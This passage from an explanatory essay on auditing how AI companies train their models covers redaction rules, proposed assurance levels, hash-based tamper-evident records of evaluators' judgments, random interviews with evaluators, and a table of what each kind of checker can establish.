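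Neither misuse nor commercial secrecy, the concerns Anthropic cites to justify confidentiality, is a strong reason to withhold the share of judgments on which two evaluators agreed.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. The company might show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its premises. To discourage excessive redaction, the agreement could require the company to give a reason for each redaction and let a third party overrule redactions. Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

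### Levels of assurance

Two companies could both say an outsider had "audited" their evaluators, even if one auditor read a summary and the other checked the original records. Brundage, who works at the auditing organisation AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear.

Level 1 matched the best practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

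Suppose a company says that two evaluators agree on 80% of its preference pairs. At the first level, an auditor might check that the company's report supports the figure. At the second, the auditor might recalculate it from the raw judgments and interview some of the evaluators. To reach the fourth, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had invented the judgments or trained on a different set.

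The proposal covers more than catastrophic risks. One of its four categories is harm that emerges as people use AI, such as addiction and help with self-harm, so auditors could examine how a companion app is trained to win approval. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, so a model's certificate for passing a sycophancy test would expire when the company added a new reward signal.

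### Records that a company cannot quietly change

Tamper-evident records would make the second level more reliable and could help with the higher ones. At the end of each day, the company would run its file of evaluators' judgments through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and send the code to a regulator. Changing a single judgment would change the code. An auditor who obtained the file a year later could recalculate the code and compare it with the regulator's copy. The regulator would receive only the code, so the company would reveal no trade secrets by sending it.

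This would stop a company from deleting 500 awkward judgments after a complaint. It wouldn't show that the judgments were honest when the company recorded them, or that the company used that file for training. An auditor could check the training by repeating a short stretch of it from a saved version of the model, using the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next saved version. This requires expensive computers, and small random differences between runs would make the comparison inexact. Even without this check, the codes would strengthen existing rules. Chinese assessors already examine annotators' test results and work logs, and codes sent on the day the logs were made would show whether a company had changed them before the assessors arrived.

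People who did the work can reveal what the records omit. An evaluator may remember a supervisor telling them to approve anything that looked polite, although the written instructions said to check the facts. But each evaluator sees only a small part of the process. A whistleblower channel should be open to contractors' staff, whom SB 53's main protection probably doesn't cover, and should accept a copy of the instructions as evidence.

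Auditors should interview evaluators at random rather than wait for someone to complain. If 5% of evaluators received improper instructions, an auditor who interviewed 59 would have a 95% chance of meeting at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The auditor should choose the names from payroll records, because a company that chose them could leave out anyone likely to cause trouble. Evaluators would still have to be willing to talk, so no manager should be present at the interviews.

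### What each kind of checker can establish

The table applies when auditors are competent and independent and companies give them genuine records. Each row adds to the ones above it, except the last, which lists what no one can yet establish, even with full access.

| Who is checking | Evaluator error | Misspecified reward | Shallow safety behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, reading what companies publish | What the company says about its evaluators, and whether its account changes | Which reward signals and principles the company admits to using | The company's own test results, if it publishes them |
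| A black-box tester | Wrong answers where the truth is known, but not whether evaluators caused them | How sycophantic the model is and, with planted data, some evidence of what the company trained on | How often the whole product fails when the wording, language or length of a conversation changes |
| An auditor with the weights | Signs that the model knows things it has learned to withhold | Which answers training favoured, and the reward model's errors if the company provides that model | How the model behaves without filters, how deep its refusals go and how easily fine-tuning removes them |
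| An auditor with process access | Who the evaluators were, what they saw and were told, how consistent they were and how often independent experts disagree with them | The reward signals and their weights, when they changed and which objections managers overruled | Which conditions the company trained and tested for, and which results it left out |
| No one yet | Which judgment is right when experts can't check the answer or people's values conflict | Whether a reward that looks sound will serve people well over many years | Whether refusals will hold under conditions that nobody has thought to test |
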